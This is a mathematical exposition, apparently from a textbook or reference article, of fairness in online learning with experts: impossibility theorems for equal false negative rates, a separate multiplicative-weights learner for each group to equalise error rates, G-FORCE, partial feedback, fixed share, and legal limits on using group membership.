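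In the second half the learner has to switch to the noisy expert. If it stayed with the always-negative expert, it would finish with 4,000 errors, compared with the noisy expert's 2,080. A learner that made 1,000 errors in the first half has made 40 fewer than the noisy expert. In the second half the always-negative expert is wrong about 75 per cent of patients and the noisy expert about 26 per cent, so each round spent on the always-negative expert adds 0.49 errors on average. The learner can spend about 82 of the 4,000 rounds that way before it loses its lead, apart from an allowance for regret that becomes negligible in a long run.

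Now consider only the bacterial patients. Half of those in group A come in the first half, when the learner misses nearly all of them, and half come in the second, when it misses about a quarter. The false negative rate in group A therefore approaches

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58 .$$

All the bacterial patients in group B come in the second half, so group B's false negative rate approaches 1/4. The gap between the two groups is 3/8. Group A also has more false positives, because all of group B's negative patients come while the learner is following an expert that never predicts positive.

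The full proof gives a false negative rate of at least $5/8-\sqrt\varepsilon$ in group A and at most $1/4+33\sqrt\varepsilon$ in group B, so the gap is at least $3/8-34\sqrt\varepsilon$. The proof's last line has $3/8+34\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is a sign error, but the theorem still holds because the adversary can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small. The constants are very loose, and the bound is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001. The count of 82 allowable rounds gives a better bound for an ordinary no-regret learner. With $\beta=0.26$, its false negative rate in group B is at most about 27.5 per cent, and the gap is at least 36 percentage points in a long run.

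Over 8,000 patients, Hedge can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 25 per cent from one of 26 per cent, so the gap between its false negative rates in the two groups would be smaller than in a much longer run. But if the noisy expert errs 30 per cent of the time and Hedge uses a learning rate of 0.026, 8,000 patients are enough to produce false negative rates of about 64 per cent in group A and 38 per cent in group B, ignoring random variation.

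A similar but less abrupt sequence would occur in practice if an infection circulated in one district all year and reached a neighbouring district in July. The learner would make most of its false negatives while positive patients were still rare, and nearly all the positive patients at that stage would live in the first district.

### A learner that uses group

A learner that knows each patient's group could do better on that sequence by following the noisy expert from the start for group A and switching to it halfway through for group B. It would then miss about 26 per cent of bacterial patients in both groups. Hardt and colleagues likewise use group membership to correct an unfair predictor. Blum and colleagues therefore needed a different sequence to show that knowing the group is not enough.

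Let group A be a minority that makes up a share $b<0.49$ of the patients. One expert always predicts negative and the other always predicts positive. The adversary is now adaptive, meaning it sees the learner's weights before choosing each outcome.

1. For the first 1/101 of the run, everyone in group B is negative. A patient in group A is positive if the learner has at least about 99 per cent of its weight on the always-negative expert, and negative otherwise.
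2. For the rest of the run, everyone in group B is positive and everyone in group A is negative.

The learner could avoid the trap by keeping its weight on the always-negative expert below 99 per cent for every patient from group A. Those patients would all be negative, so the learner would lose slightly more than 0.01 on each while the always-negative expert lost nothing. The adversary would then make everyone negative for the rest of the run, and the learner's approximate regret would grow in proportion to $T$. The exact threshold is $(99-2\varepsilon)/100$, which makes the learner's loss just large enough for this argument to work even if its weight occasionally crosses the threshold.

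A no-regret learner therefore has to cross the threshold often enough to produce a fixed proportion of positive patients in group A. It predicts negative for each of these patients with near certainty, so its false negative rate in group A is about 99 per cent.

In group B, every positive patient comes in the second phase. The always-positive expert is then wrong only about group A, plus at most the whole of the short first phase, so it is wrong in fewer than about half of all rounds. The learner has to do nearly as well, which limits how many patients in group B it can miss. Blum and colleagues bound its false negative rate there by $\tfrac12/(1-b)$ in the limit, and the gap is at least

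$$0.99-\frac{0.5}{1-b}=\frac{0.49-0.99\,b}{1-b}.$$

This is about 0.43 when the minority is 10 per cent of patients and 0.28 when it is 30 per cent. It falls to zero as $b$ approaches 0.495.

The true gap can be much larger, because the proof rounds the always-positive expert's error rate up to one half. If we use the minority's actual share $b$ instead, the same argument gives an upper bound of $(b+0.01)/(1-b)$ on the false negative rate in group B. The gap is then at least 0.87 for a minority of 10 per cent and 0.55 for one of 30 per cent.

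Suppose a learner runs Hedge separately in each group, with a learning rate of 0.05, on a million patients of whom 10 per cent are in group A. About 990 patients from group A arrive in the first phase. The first 92 are negative, which raises the weight on the always-negative expert to the threshold of 99 per cent. The next patient is positive, which lowers the weight to just below the threshold, and from then on the outcomes alternate. The learner misses about 99 per cent of the roughly 450 positive patients in group A. In group B it sees about 8,900 negative patients and then 891,000 positive ones. It misses about the first 8,900 positive patients, or 1 per cent of them.

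This sequence is much more artificial than the one for learners that ignore group, since an infection does not depend on how confident the clinic's software is. But people who try to deceive a system may behave this way. Fraudsters, for instance, may wait until a bank has stopped checking a certain kind of account. The minimum number of positive patients that the theorem guarantees in group A is also very small, as low as one in 10,201 of the group's members. In the example with a million patients, that would be about ten people, although Hedge produces many more.

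Blum and colleagues say that the result cannot extend to the case where the groups are equally large and half of each has positive outcomes. They left open how balanced the groups and outcomes must be before a learner that uses group membership can keep false negative rates equal. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have settled this. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (2021) gives general conditions for combining goals, but in a different setting, where an adversary can't change the payoff function from round to round.

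### Drawing people at random

A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Blum and colleagues suggested dropping the assumption that every expert is fair and instead weakening the adversary, for example by drawing outcomes from a distribution. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) takes a similar approach with a method called G-FORCE, which appeared at IJCAI in 2021. The analysis assumes that people are drawn independently at random, that the learner sees every true outcome, and that each expert's error rates differ between groups by at most $\epsilon$.

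If all the experts are exactly fair, random arrival already makes the problem easy, so G-FORCE is more useful when they are not. It runs four copies of multiplicative weights, one for each combination of group and outcome, and handles each person as follows.

1. It knows the person's group but not the outcome, so it chooses at random between that group's copy for positive outcomes and its copy for negative outcomes.
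2. It draws an expert according to the weights in the chosen copy and uses that expert's prediction.
3. When the true outcome appears, it updates only the copy for that group and outcome.

Choosing the wrong copy usually causes extra errors. G-FORCE estimates how many, and sets the probabilities in step 1 so that these errors add about the same amount to each group's false negative rate, and likewise for false positives. With $d$ experts and a learning rate $\eta$, its expected loss is at most

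$$(1+\eta)\,L_{f^*}+\frac{4\ln d}{\eta}+C ,$$

where $L_{f^*}$ is the best expert's loss and $C$ is the total cost of choosing the wrong copy. The first two terms are the usual bound, with four learners to train instead of one. But $C$ can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so G-FORCE is not always a no-regret learner. It tries to make both $C$ and the differences between groups zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible, in which case it takes the closest fit.

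The fairness guarantee is also approximate. Even with perfectly fair experts and ideal probabilities in step 1, the bound on the gap in false positive rates is a multiple of the best expert's false positive rate. At the learning rate of 0.35 that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments, the multiple is about 0.68, so a best expert with a false positive rate of 20 per cent gives a bound of 13.5 percentage points. At a learning rate of 0.05, the multiple would be about 0.1.

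Sun and colleagues compared G-FORCE with running a separate multiplicative-weights learner for each group, which Blum and colleagues had proposed for equalizing overall error rates. In an artificial test with 10,000 people, each of four experts was perfect for one combination of group and outcome and guessed at random for the other three. Group A made up 90 per cent of the people, and 70 per cent of its members had positive outcomes, compared with 30 per cent in group B. The separate learners had gaps of 0.49 between the groups in both false positive and false negative rates, while G-FORCE had gaps of 0.18 and 0.19. When 60 per cent of group B had positive outcomes, the separate learners had gaps of only about 0.02, and G-FORCE had slightly larger gaps of 0.03 and 0.05.

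They also trained five standard classifiers on each of three real datasets, then simulated the remaining people arriving in random order. The table shows the average gaps between groups.

| Dataset (number of arrivals) | False positive gap, separate learners | False positive gap, G-FORCE | False negative gap, separate learners | False negative gap, G-FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (24,421) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
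| COMPAS (1,584) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| German credit (300) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The clearest improvement was in false negatives on the income data, where average regret rose from about 0.00 to 0.01, or roughly one extra error per hundred people. On the other two datasets, average regret stayed at about 0.01, and the improvements were small compared with the variation between runs. None of these experiments used the sequences from the impossibility theorems, because the order of arrival was always random.

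*Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023) presents Aranyani, another practical method, which trains decision trees as data arrive instead of combining fixed experts. It aims for equalized odds by keeping running averages of each tree node's output for every combination of group and outcome, and using them to reduce the differences between groups.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

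*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that people are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. Its problem is harder in other respects, because the learner sees the true outcome only for people it accepts, as a lender does, and must be fair in every round, not just over the whole run.

In this setting a positive prediction means acceptance, and a learner is fair if its false positive rates for two groups differ by at most a chosen amount. The same results hold for false negative rates. The learner may choose among classifiers at random, and a random mix of unfair classifiers can be fair. In one of the paper's examples, a lender has one rule that accepts all women and no men, and another that accepts all men and no women. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to pick the rule, everyone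 has the same chance of a loan.

Their algorithm starts by accepting everybody for roughly $\sqrt T$ rounds. This reveals everyone's outcome, and it is fair because the false positive rate is 100 per cent in both groups. The algorithm uses the data from these rounds to find mixtures of classifiers that are approximately fair. For the remaining rounds it chooses among those mixtures, balancing accuracy against the need to keep learning about people it might otherwise reject.

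Regret is the learner's extra loss compared with the best mixture whose gap is at most $\gamma$. The learner's own gap may exceed $\gamma$ by a small allowance, and a smaller allowance means more regret. For any $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, an allowance of order $T^{-\alpha}$ gives regret of order $T^{2\alpha}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, then for a million applicants $\alpha=0.25$ gives an allowance of about 0.03 and regret of about 1,000, while $\alpha=0.3$ gives an allowance of about 0.016 and regret of about 4,000. With $\alpha=0.25$, the lender begins by granting about 1,000 loans without screening.

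Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in general. They construct two almost identical distributions and two classifiers that are accurate on both. Only one of the classifiers is fair, and which one depends on the distribution. To detect a difference of size $\gamma$, the learner needs about $1/\gamma^2$ observations. Until then it can't safely rely on either classifier, so it has to accept or reject everybody much of the time. Each such round adds a fixed amount to its regret.

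This drawback is mild, since average regret still vanishes whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/2. But regret compares the learner with the best *fair* mixture, so it does not include any accuracy lost by excluding unfair classifiers. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) measures unfairness by the individual assessments that a panel of auditors objects to, rather than by group rates.

Both Sun and colleagues and Bechavod and colleagues still aim for equal false positive or false negative rates, but they drop the assumption that an adversary chooses the examples. Blum and colleagues keep that assumption and aim for equal overall error rates instead.

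## Separate learners for each group keep error rates equal, 2018

Blum and colleagues proved that no-regret learners can't keep false negative rates equal across groups, then proposed equal error rates as a measure of fairness that such learners can satisfy. A learner that runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group keeps the groups' error rates nearly equal and still does about as well as the best expert.

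Equal error rates are easier to achieve than equal false negative rates because the learner can have access to each person's group before it predicts. A group's error rate covers everyone in the group, so the learner can keep a separate record for exactly those people. It can't do this for a false negative rate, which covers only people with positive outcomes, because those outcomes are unknown when people arrive.

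### When equal error rates make sense

Blum and colleagues give speech recognition, recommender systems and online advertising as examples of tasks where all mistakes are about equally bad. A speech recogniser gets each word right or wrong, and has no positive and negative outcomes to distinguish. They also argue that in medicine it is morally objectionable to experiment on one group of patients to improve treatment for another, and that every group can reasonably expect care of the same quality.

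Speech researchers already compare groups in this way, and a survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), lists comparisons of word error rates among the field's measures of fairness. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. All nine had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers. Commercial systems that answer spoken questions have similar gaps. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8 per cent of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1 per cent for Mandarin-accented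 ones.

Equal error rates are not enough if they are high. The speech recogniser with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, Wav2Vec2-large, had a word error rate of 41.6 per cent for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity". Blum and colleagues rule out the equivalent for online learners by also requiring low regret, so a learner can't equalise its error rates by doing much worse than the best expert.

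A more serious weakness is that false positives in one group can offset false negatives in another. Blum and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and half of each group is qualified. A racist official admits everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. The official wrongly admits 50 people from the first group and rejects 50 qualified people from the second, so the error rate is 50 per cent in both. Checking for equalized odds would reveal the discrimination, because the false negative rate is zero in the first group and 100 per cent in the second. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with loans granted to all men and no women, and warns that accuracy alone can hide severe prejudice.

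According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), researchers seldom use equal error rates because the measure values correct negative and correct positive predictions equally. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers the measure unsuitable for predicting child maltreatment, for example, because missing a child at risk does more damage than wrongly flagging a safe child. However, *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) notes that equalized odds may be too restrictive where the two kinds of error do society about the same harm.

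We usually have to choose between equalized odds and equal error rates. Two groups that satisfy equalized odds have equal error rates only if they have the same share of positive outcomes or if the false negative rate equals the false positive rate. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) derives the same two exceptions and adds that equal shares of positive outcomes are rare in real data. The first exception applies to the admissions example, so a fair official there could satisfy both criteria.

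### Why low regret is not enough

A short calculation explains when a learner has equal error rates. Let $n_g$ be the number of people in group $g$, $\hat L_g$ the learner's total loss on them, and $L_{f,g}$ the total loss of expert $f$ on them. If all the experts are fair in isolation, each has a single error rate $r_f=L_{f,g}/n_g$ that is the same in every group. The expert with the lowest rate, $r^*$, is therefore the best expert in every group. The learner's average regret on group $g$ is

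$$\bar R_g=\frac{\hat L_g}{n_g}-r^* .$$

Subtracting one group's average regret from another's makes $r^*$ cancel:

$$\frac{\hat L_A}{n_A}-\frac{\hat L_B}{n_B}=\bar R_A-\bar R_B .$$

So the gap between two groups' error rates is exactly the difference between the learner's average regrets on them.

An ordinary regret guarantee only limits how large regret can be. Suppose the best expert has an error rate of 30 per cent in both groups, and the learner has rates of 31 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B. Its average regret is 0.01 in group A and −0.25 in group B. Both satisfy a guarantee that average regret is at most 0.01, but the learner's error rates differ by 26 percentage points. To keep this gap small, we also need a limit on how far the learner's loss can fall below the best expert's in any group.

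If average regret is at most $u$ in every group, the gap can't exceed $r^*+u$, because error rates can't be below zero. Large gaps are therefore possible only when even the best expert makes many errors. If the best expert errs 2 per cent of the time, a learner that outperforms it in one group can create a gap of at most slightly more than two percentage points.

The same calculation works for false negative rates if we count only the rounds with positive outcomes. But a learner can't control its regret on those rounds separately, because it doesn't know which rounds they are until after it has predicted.

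### One copy of multiplicative weights per group

The learner that Blum and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every combination of expert and group. When a person from group $g$ arrives, it uses only group $g$'s weights and updates only those. Each group therefore has its own learner, which behaves as if nobody else existed. The upper bound for multiplicative weights applies to each copy:

$$\hat L_g\le(1+\eta)\,L_{f,g}+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}\quad\text{for every expert } f.$$

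The lower bound that Blum and colleagues use is

$$\hat L_g\ge(1-4\eta)\,L^*_g ,$$

where $L^*_g$ is the best expert's loss on the group. It follows from the earlier result that multiplicative weights never has negative regret, which gives the stronger bound $\hat L_g\ge L^*_g$. The looser bound is enough for the proof.

Dividing both bounds by the size of the group gives

$$(1-4\eta)\,r^*\;\le\;\frac{\hat L_g}{n_g}\;\le\;(1+\eta)\,r^*+\frac{\ln d}{\eta\,n_g}.$$

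Every group's error rate is in this range, so if each group has at least $n$ members, the gap between any two groups is at most

$$5\eta\,r^*+\frac{\ln d}{\eta\,n}.$$

To keep the gap below a chosen $\alpha$, set $\eta=\alpha/6$. The first term is then at most $5\alpha/6$, since $r^*$ can't exceed 1. The second is at most $\alpha/6$ once every group has

$$n=\frac{6\ln d}{\eta\,\alpha}=\frac{36\ln d}{\alpha^2}$$

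members. This completes the proof.

For ten experts and a gap of at most five percentage points ($\alpha=0.05$), the learning rate is about 0.0083 and the proof requires about 33,000 people in each group. If one group makes up 10 per cent of a clinic's patients, the clinic must see about 330,000 patients before the guarantee applies. Halving the allowed gap requires four times as many people, while going from ten experts to a thousand requires three times as many. The five-point limit covers the worst case, in which even the best expert is always wrong. If the best expert's error rate is 20 per cent, the same formula limits the gap to 1.7 percentage points at 33,000 people per group.

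The learner pays for equality by having to learn separately in each group. Adding the upper bounds for the groups gives a total loss of at most

$$(1+\eta)\,L^*+\frac{|\mathcal G|\ln d}{\eta},$$

where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups and $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss. In the example, the second term is about 276 errors per group. With two groups of 33,000 people and a best expert that errs 20 per cent of the time, the learner makes at most about 660 more errors than the best expert, or 1 per cent of all predictions. If this is more regret than the user can accept over a long run, the theorem also allows a smaller learning rate, but the learner then needs more people from each group before the guarantee on equality applies.

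This result lets the adversary choose each person's group as well as the outcome, whereas in the impossibility theorems for false negative rates, people from the two groups arrive at random. It covers any number of groups and any loss between 0 and 1. Word error rates can exceed 100 per cent if a speech recogniser adds enough words, so they would need to be capped at 1 to qualify.

### Experts that are only roughly fair

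The theorem also holds approximately if the experts are only approximately fair. If each expert's error rate differs between groups by at most $\kappa$, the learner's differs by at most $\alpha+\kappa$. The best expert may differ between groups, but the lowest error rates in any two groups can't differ by more than $\kappa$, because the best expert in one group has an error rate at most $\kappa$ higher in the other. The rest of the proof is unchanged. For example, if each expert's error rate differs between groups by at most three percentage points and the learner is set for $\alpha=0.05$, the learner's error rate differs by at most eight points.

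Separate copies add little inequality, but they don't remove inequality that the experts already have. Suppose a learner combined the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested, with one copy for each ethnic group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest word error rate for Black speakers, so in a long run the learner's rate for them would approach 8.5 per cent. Its rate for white speakers would approach 2.8 per cent or less, so the gap would still be nearly six percentage points.

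### Equal error rates and opposite decisions

The theorem also doesn't prevent the injustice in the admissions example, and the proposed learner can even produce it. Suppose a college uses two experts, one that would admit everyone and one that would admit nobody. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, so each expert has an error rate of 50 per cent in both groups. Each expert's false negative and false positive rates are also the same in both groups. The qualified people apply first in group A and last in group B.

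A separate copy of Hedge with $\eta=0.1$ runs in each group. In group A the first 500 applicants are all qualified, so the copy quickly moves its weight to the expert that admits everyone. When the unqualified applicants arrive, that expert has a lead of 500, and the copy keeps following it until the lead is almost gone. The copy for group B does the reverse and follows the expert that admits nobody.

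| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted, out of 1,000 | 986 | 14 |
| Error rate | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| False negative rate | 1.4% | 98.7% |

The learner has almost exactly equal error rates and almost no regret, yet it admits nearly everyone from one group and nearly nobody from the other. It treats the groups differently only because of the order in which people applied. The sequence is contrived, and better experts would limit how far the learner could go wrong. But this example is a reason to use equal error rates only where the two kinds of error are interchangeable.

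### Why one shared copy fails

A simpler method would be to run a single copy of multiplicative weights for all groups. Its total regret is also never negative, but it can still do much better than the best expert in one group and much worse than the best expert in another.

Blum and colleagues prove that an adversary can push the gap in error rates between groups arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points when a group-unaware learner has vanishing approximate regret and its weights depend only on the difference between the experts' total losses. Such learners include multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate and *follow the perturbed leader*, which adds random noise to the experts' total losses and then follows the expert with the lowest result.

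The sequence has two experts and four phases of equal length. In each phase, everyone belongs to the same group, one expert is always right and the other is always wrong. The table gives the errors of a shared copy of Hedge with $\eta=0.1$ when each phase has 1,000 rounds.

| Phase | Group | Expert who is right | Hedge's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | Expert 1 | 7.2 |
| II | B | Expert 2 | 993.3 |
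| III | A | Expert 2 | 7.2 |
| IV | B | Expert 1 | 993.3 |

Each expert is right in one of group A's phases and one of group B's, so each has an error rate of 50 per cent in both groups. Hedge has an error rate of 0.7 per cent in group A and 99.3 per cent in group B.

In phase I, Hedge soon learns to follow expert 1, which is right, and group A benefits. As in the earlier example with one switch, Hedge keeps following expert 1 until the last few rounds of phase II, even though expert 1 is now wrong about everyone in group B. The experts are level again at the start of phase III, so Hedge can quickly learn to follow expert 2, this time for group A. In phase IV, group B again arrives just after the correct expert changes. Group B therefore always gets the rounds in which the leading expert's lead is shrinking, while group A gets those in which it is growing.

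The proof for the whole class of learners works the same way. In phase I the learner has to find the right expert quickly, because that expert might continue to make no errors. In phase II the difference between the experts' totals passes back through the same values, so the learner uses the same weights again. But the other expert is now right, so group B loses at each value what group A gained there.

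Over the whole run, Hedge makes about 2,001 errors, only one more than either expert, so its total regret does not reveal the difference between the groups. Its regret is about −986 on group A and +987 on group B. Each group has 2,000 people, so the average regrets are about −0.49 and +0.49, and the difference between them equals the gap of nearly 99 percentage points in error rates.

On the same sequence, each separate copy gets 1,000 rounds in which one expert succeeds, then 1,000 in which the other does. Each copy makes about 1,000.5 errors, so both groups have an error rate of 50 per cent. The total is again about 2,001 errors, but nearly a thousand of them have moved from group B to group A.

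The adversary needs only partial control over when each group arrives. Suppose a fifth of the people in each phase come from the other group, spread evenly through the phase. Both experts still have an error rate of 50 per cent in each group, while shared Hedge has about 20 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. If the groups are equally mixed in every phase, the gap disappears. A shared learner is therefore most likely to have unequal error rates where one group tends to arrive just after conditions change, for example if a clinic sees one district's patients at the start of each outbreak and another's at the end.

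### When the learner may not use group membership

Separate copies work only if the learner knows each person's group and uses it in every prediction. Blum and colleagues mention that the law often prevents this, for example in hiring. U.S. employment discrimination law (U.S. Code, 2011) bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring system that gave the same test results different weights for men and women would probably break this rule, even if its purpose was to make error rates equal.

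American credit law has a similar rule. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders generally may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The rule is less strict about age. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, which is close to having a separate learner for each age group. If older applicants have their own scorecard, the lender must make sure it doesn't count their age against them.

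A lender that can't use separate copies of a learner for racial groups might have to use a shared one, which risks unequal error rates. American regulators used to check for this kind of unintended inequality with statistical tests for *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB decided in April 2026 to stop using these tests under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its rule now covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and someone intends them to help or harm a group, so it would not cover a shared learner that harmed one group by accident.

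The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a new article of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once the bias is corrected. This rule seems better suited to a one-off correction than to separate copies of a learner for each group, which require every new person's group for as long as they run.

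Even where the law allows separate copies, the learner may not know who belongs to which group. Speech researchers can compare accents in the Common Voice recordings because speakers reported their own accents, but a phone service would usually have to guess a caller's accent from the voice. The theorem would then guarantee nearly equal error rates between the guessed groups, if the experts were fair to those groups. If the guesses were often wrong, the real groups could still have unequal error rates.

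## Why a learner that follows changes makes error rates unequal, 2018

Even if a clinic knows every patient's group and may use it, running a separate copy of a learner for each group keeps error rates equal only if the learner is suitable. Multiplicative weights is suitable because it never does better than the best single expert. Fixed share sometimes does much better than that expert, because it can follow changes in which expert is best. Switching to separate copies of fixed share could greatly reduce a clinic's errors, but nearly all of the improvement might go to one group.

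### The same patients in a different order

Suppose 1,000 patients from each of two groups visit the clinic, and both groups bring the same 1,000 cases. Expert 1 alone is right in 500 of these cases, and expert 2 alone is right in the other 500. Each expert therefore has an error rate of 50 per cent in both groups.

The two groups differ only in the order in which their cases arrive. In group B, the 500 cases that suit expert 1 come first, then the 500 that suit expert 2. In group A, the same cases come in random order. This could happen if group B lived in one district, where one illness is common in winter and another in summer, while group A were travellers who brought both illnesses all year round.

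The clinic runs a separate copy of its learner for each group. Group B then matches the earlier example with one switch, where fixed share had a total loss of 15.8. The table gives the error rates, averaged over the possible orders for group A.

| | Group A (random order) | Group B (one switch) |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 50% | 50% |
| Hedge, $\eta=0.037$ | 50.4% | 50.05% |
| Fixed share, $\eta=0.5$, $\rho=0.001$ | just over 50% | 1.6% |

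In group B, the expert who was right about the last patient is almost always right about the next one, so fixed share can follow that expert. Group A has no such pattern, and the two groups' error rates differ by about 49 percentage points.

A cleverer learner could not do much better in group A. Its task is like guessing the colour of each card in a shuffled deck of 500 red and 500 black cards, and seeing each card after guessing it. No guess affects the remaining cards, so the best strategy is to count cards and name the colour with more left. Kuba and Panholzer (2023), in *On Card guessing with two types of cards*, proved that this strategy always scores 500 plus the number of correct guesses made when equal numbers of each colour remain.

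To see why, consider the number of cards left in whichever colour has more. It starts at 500 and ends at zero. When the colours are unequal, a correct guess lowers it by one and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. When they are equal, no card can lower it. The player must therefore make exactly 500 correct guesses at times when the colours are unequal. The colours are equal, with cards still to come, about 38.6 times on average, including at the start:

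$$\frac{4^{500}}{\binom{1000}{500}}-1\approx 38.6 .$$

Half of the guesses at those times are correct, which adds about 19.3 correct guesses. The card counter is therefore right about 519 times in 1,000, an error rate of 48.1 per cent. A player who always named the opposite colour to the card counter would have an error rate of 51.9 per cent, and every learner's expected error rate in group A must be between these two rates. Hedge and fixed share have error rates slightly above 50 per cent because they favour the expert that has done better so far, and that expert has fewer successes left in the deck.

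If a fair coin decided which expert was right about each patient in group A, even counting would not help. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses losses of this kind to show that regret can't always be small. With such losses, every algorithm has an expected loss of exactly half the number of rounds.

### The theorem and its three phases

Blum and colleagues proved a similar result in 2018 with a different sequence. Their theorem concerns learners with vanishing approximate regret, which compares the learner's loss with $1+\varepsilon$ times the benchmark's loss. Here the benchmark is a sequence of experts instead of a single expert.

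Suppose a learner keeps this regret small compared with $T$ against every sequence of experts that changes at most twice. The theorem is that if we run a separate copy of the learner in each group, an adversary can make the gap in error rates exceed any value below 50 percentage points. The adversary needs two experts and three phases.

1. *Phase I* lasts for $T/2$ rounds, all with patients from group A. In each round, the expert with more of the learner's weight is wrong and the other is right. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the numbers of errors that the two experts make, so that $e_1+e_2=T/2$.
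2. *Phase II* lasts for $e_1$ rounds, all with patients from group B. Expert 1 is always wrong and expert 2 is always right.
3. *Phase III* lasts for $e_2$ rounds, also with patients from group B. Expert 2 is always wrong and expert 1 is always right.

The lengths of the last two phases make the experts fair. Expert 1 makes $e_1$ errors in each group, expert 2 makes $e_2$ in each group, and both groups have $T/2$ members.

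In group A, the learner always has at least half its weight on the expert who is wrong, so its error rate is at least 50 per cent. In group B, a benchmark that follows expert 2 in phase II and expert 1 in phase III makes no errors. Multiplying its loss by $1+\varepsilon$ still gives zero, so the learner's total loss in group B must be small compared with $T$. Its error rate there approaches zero as the run gets longer, which completes the proof.

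Fixed share meets the theorem's condition. The square-root bound given earlier is enough for ordinary shifting regret, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also have a sharper inequality for benchmarks that make few errors. Combining it with their analysis of the sharing step gives

$$\hat L\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{1-e^{-\eta}}\,L_{\text{seq}}+\frac{1}{1-e^{-\eta}}\left[\ln d+m\ln\frac d\rho+(T-1-m)\ln\frac1{1-\rho}\right],$$

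where $L_{\text{seq}}$ is the total loss of a benchmark that changes $m$ times. The factor in front of $L_{\text{seq}}$ plays the role of $1+\varepsilon$, and is about 1.27 for $\eta=0.5$. With $\rho=1/T$, the remaining terms grow only with the logarithm of $T$. For the 1,000 patients in group B of the first example, this bound is 23.6 errors, much closer to the true 15.8 than the general bound of 81. For a million patients with a single switch, and $\rho$ at one in a million, it is about 41 errors.

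On the theorem's sequence, with 1,000 patients in each group, fixed share with $\eta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.001$ has error rates of about 56 per cent in group A and 1.6 per cent in group B. Its error rate in group A is above 50 per cent because the high learning rate makes it move too much weight after each error to the other expert, which is wrong next. Separate copies of Hedge with $\eta=0.037$ have error rates of 50.5 and 50.05 per cent.

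The adversary in phase I has to know the learner's weights, even if only by calculating them in advance. The shuffled order is less contrived because it doesn't depend on the learner. The same 2,000 patients produce a large gap for every learner that does well in group B.

### Separate copies are not the cause

The benchmark for group B changes expert only once. If we extend it to the whole run by having it follow one expert throughout phase I, it changes at most twice. This suggests that the theorem should also apply to a learner that isn't divided into separate copies, provided its guarantee covers the whole run.

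It does. Write $\hat L_A$ and $\hat L_B$ for the learner's total losses in the two groups. As before, $\hat L_A$ is at least $T/4$. The better expert in phase I makes at most $T/4$ errors there, so a benchmark that follows this expert in phase I and the right expert afterwards makes at most $T/4$ errors in total. The learner's guarantee therefore gives

$$\hat L_A+\hat L_B\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,\frac T4+o(T),$$

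where $o(T)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with $T$. Since $\hat L_A$ already uses up $T/4$, at most $\varepsilon T/4+o(T)$ is left for $\hat L_B$. Each group has $T/2$ members, so the gap in error rates is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in the limit. If the adversary also puts phase III before phase II whenever expert 1 is the better expert in phase I, the benchmark needs only one change.

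The argument holds whether the learner ignores groups, runs a separate copy for each, or uses group membership in some more elaborate way. So no learner can have low shifting regret over the whole run and also keep error rates equal on every sequence. For example, a single shared copy of fixed share has almost the same error rates on the theorem's sequence as separate copies do. Guzmán and colleagues read the theorem more narrowly, as ruling out learners with low shifting regret when they run separately in each group.

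### Any learner that beats the best expert

The shuffled order leads to a more general result, which applies whether or not a learner has a guarantee about shifting regret. Suppose that on some sequence of $n$ patients, all from group B, a learner's error rate is lower than the best expert's by $\delta$. Let $n$ patients from group A then bring the same cases in random order. The expected gap between the groups is at least

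$$\delta-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}} .$$

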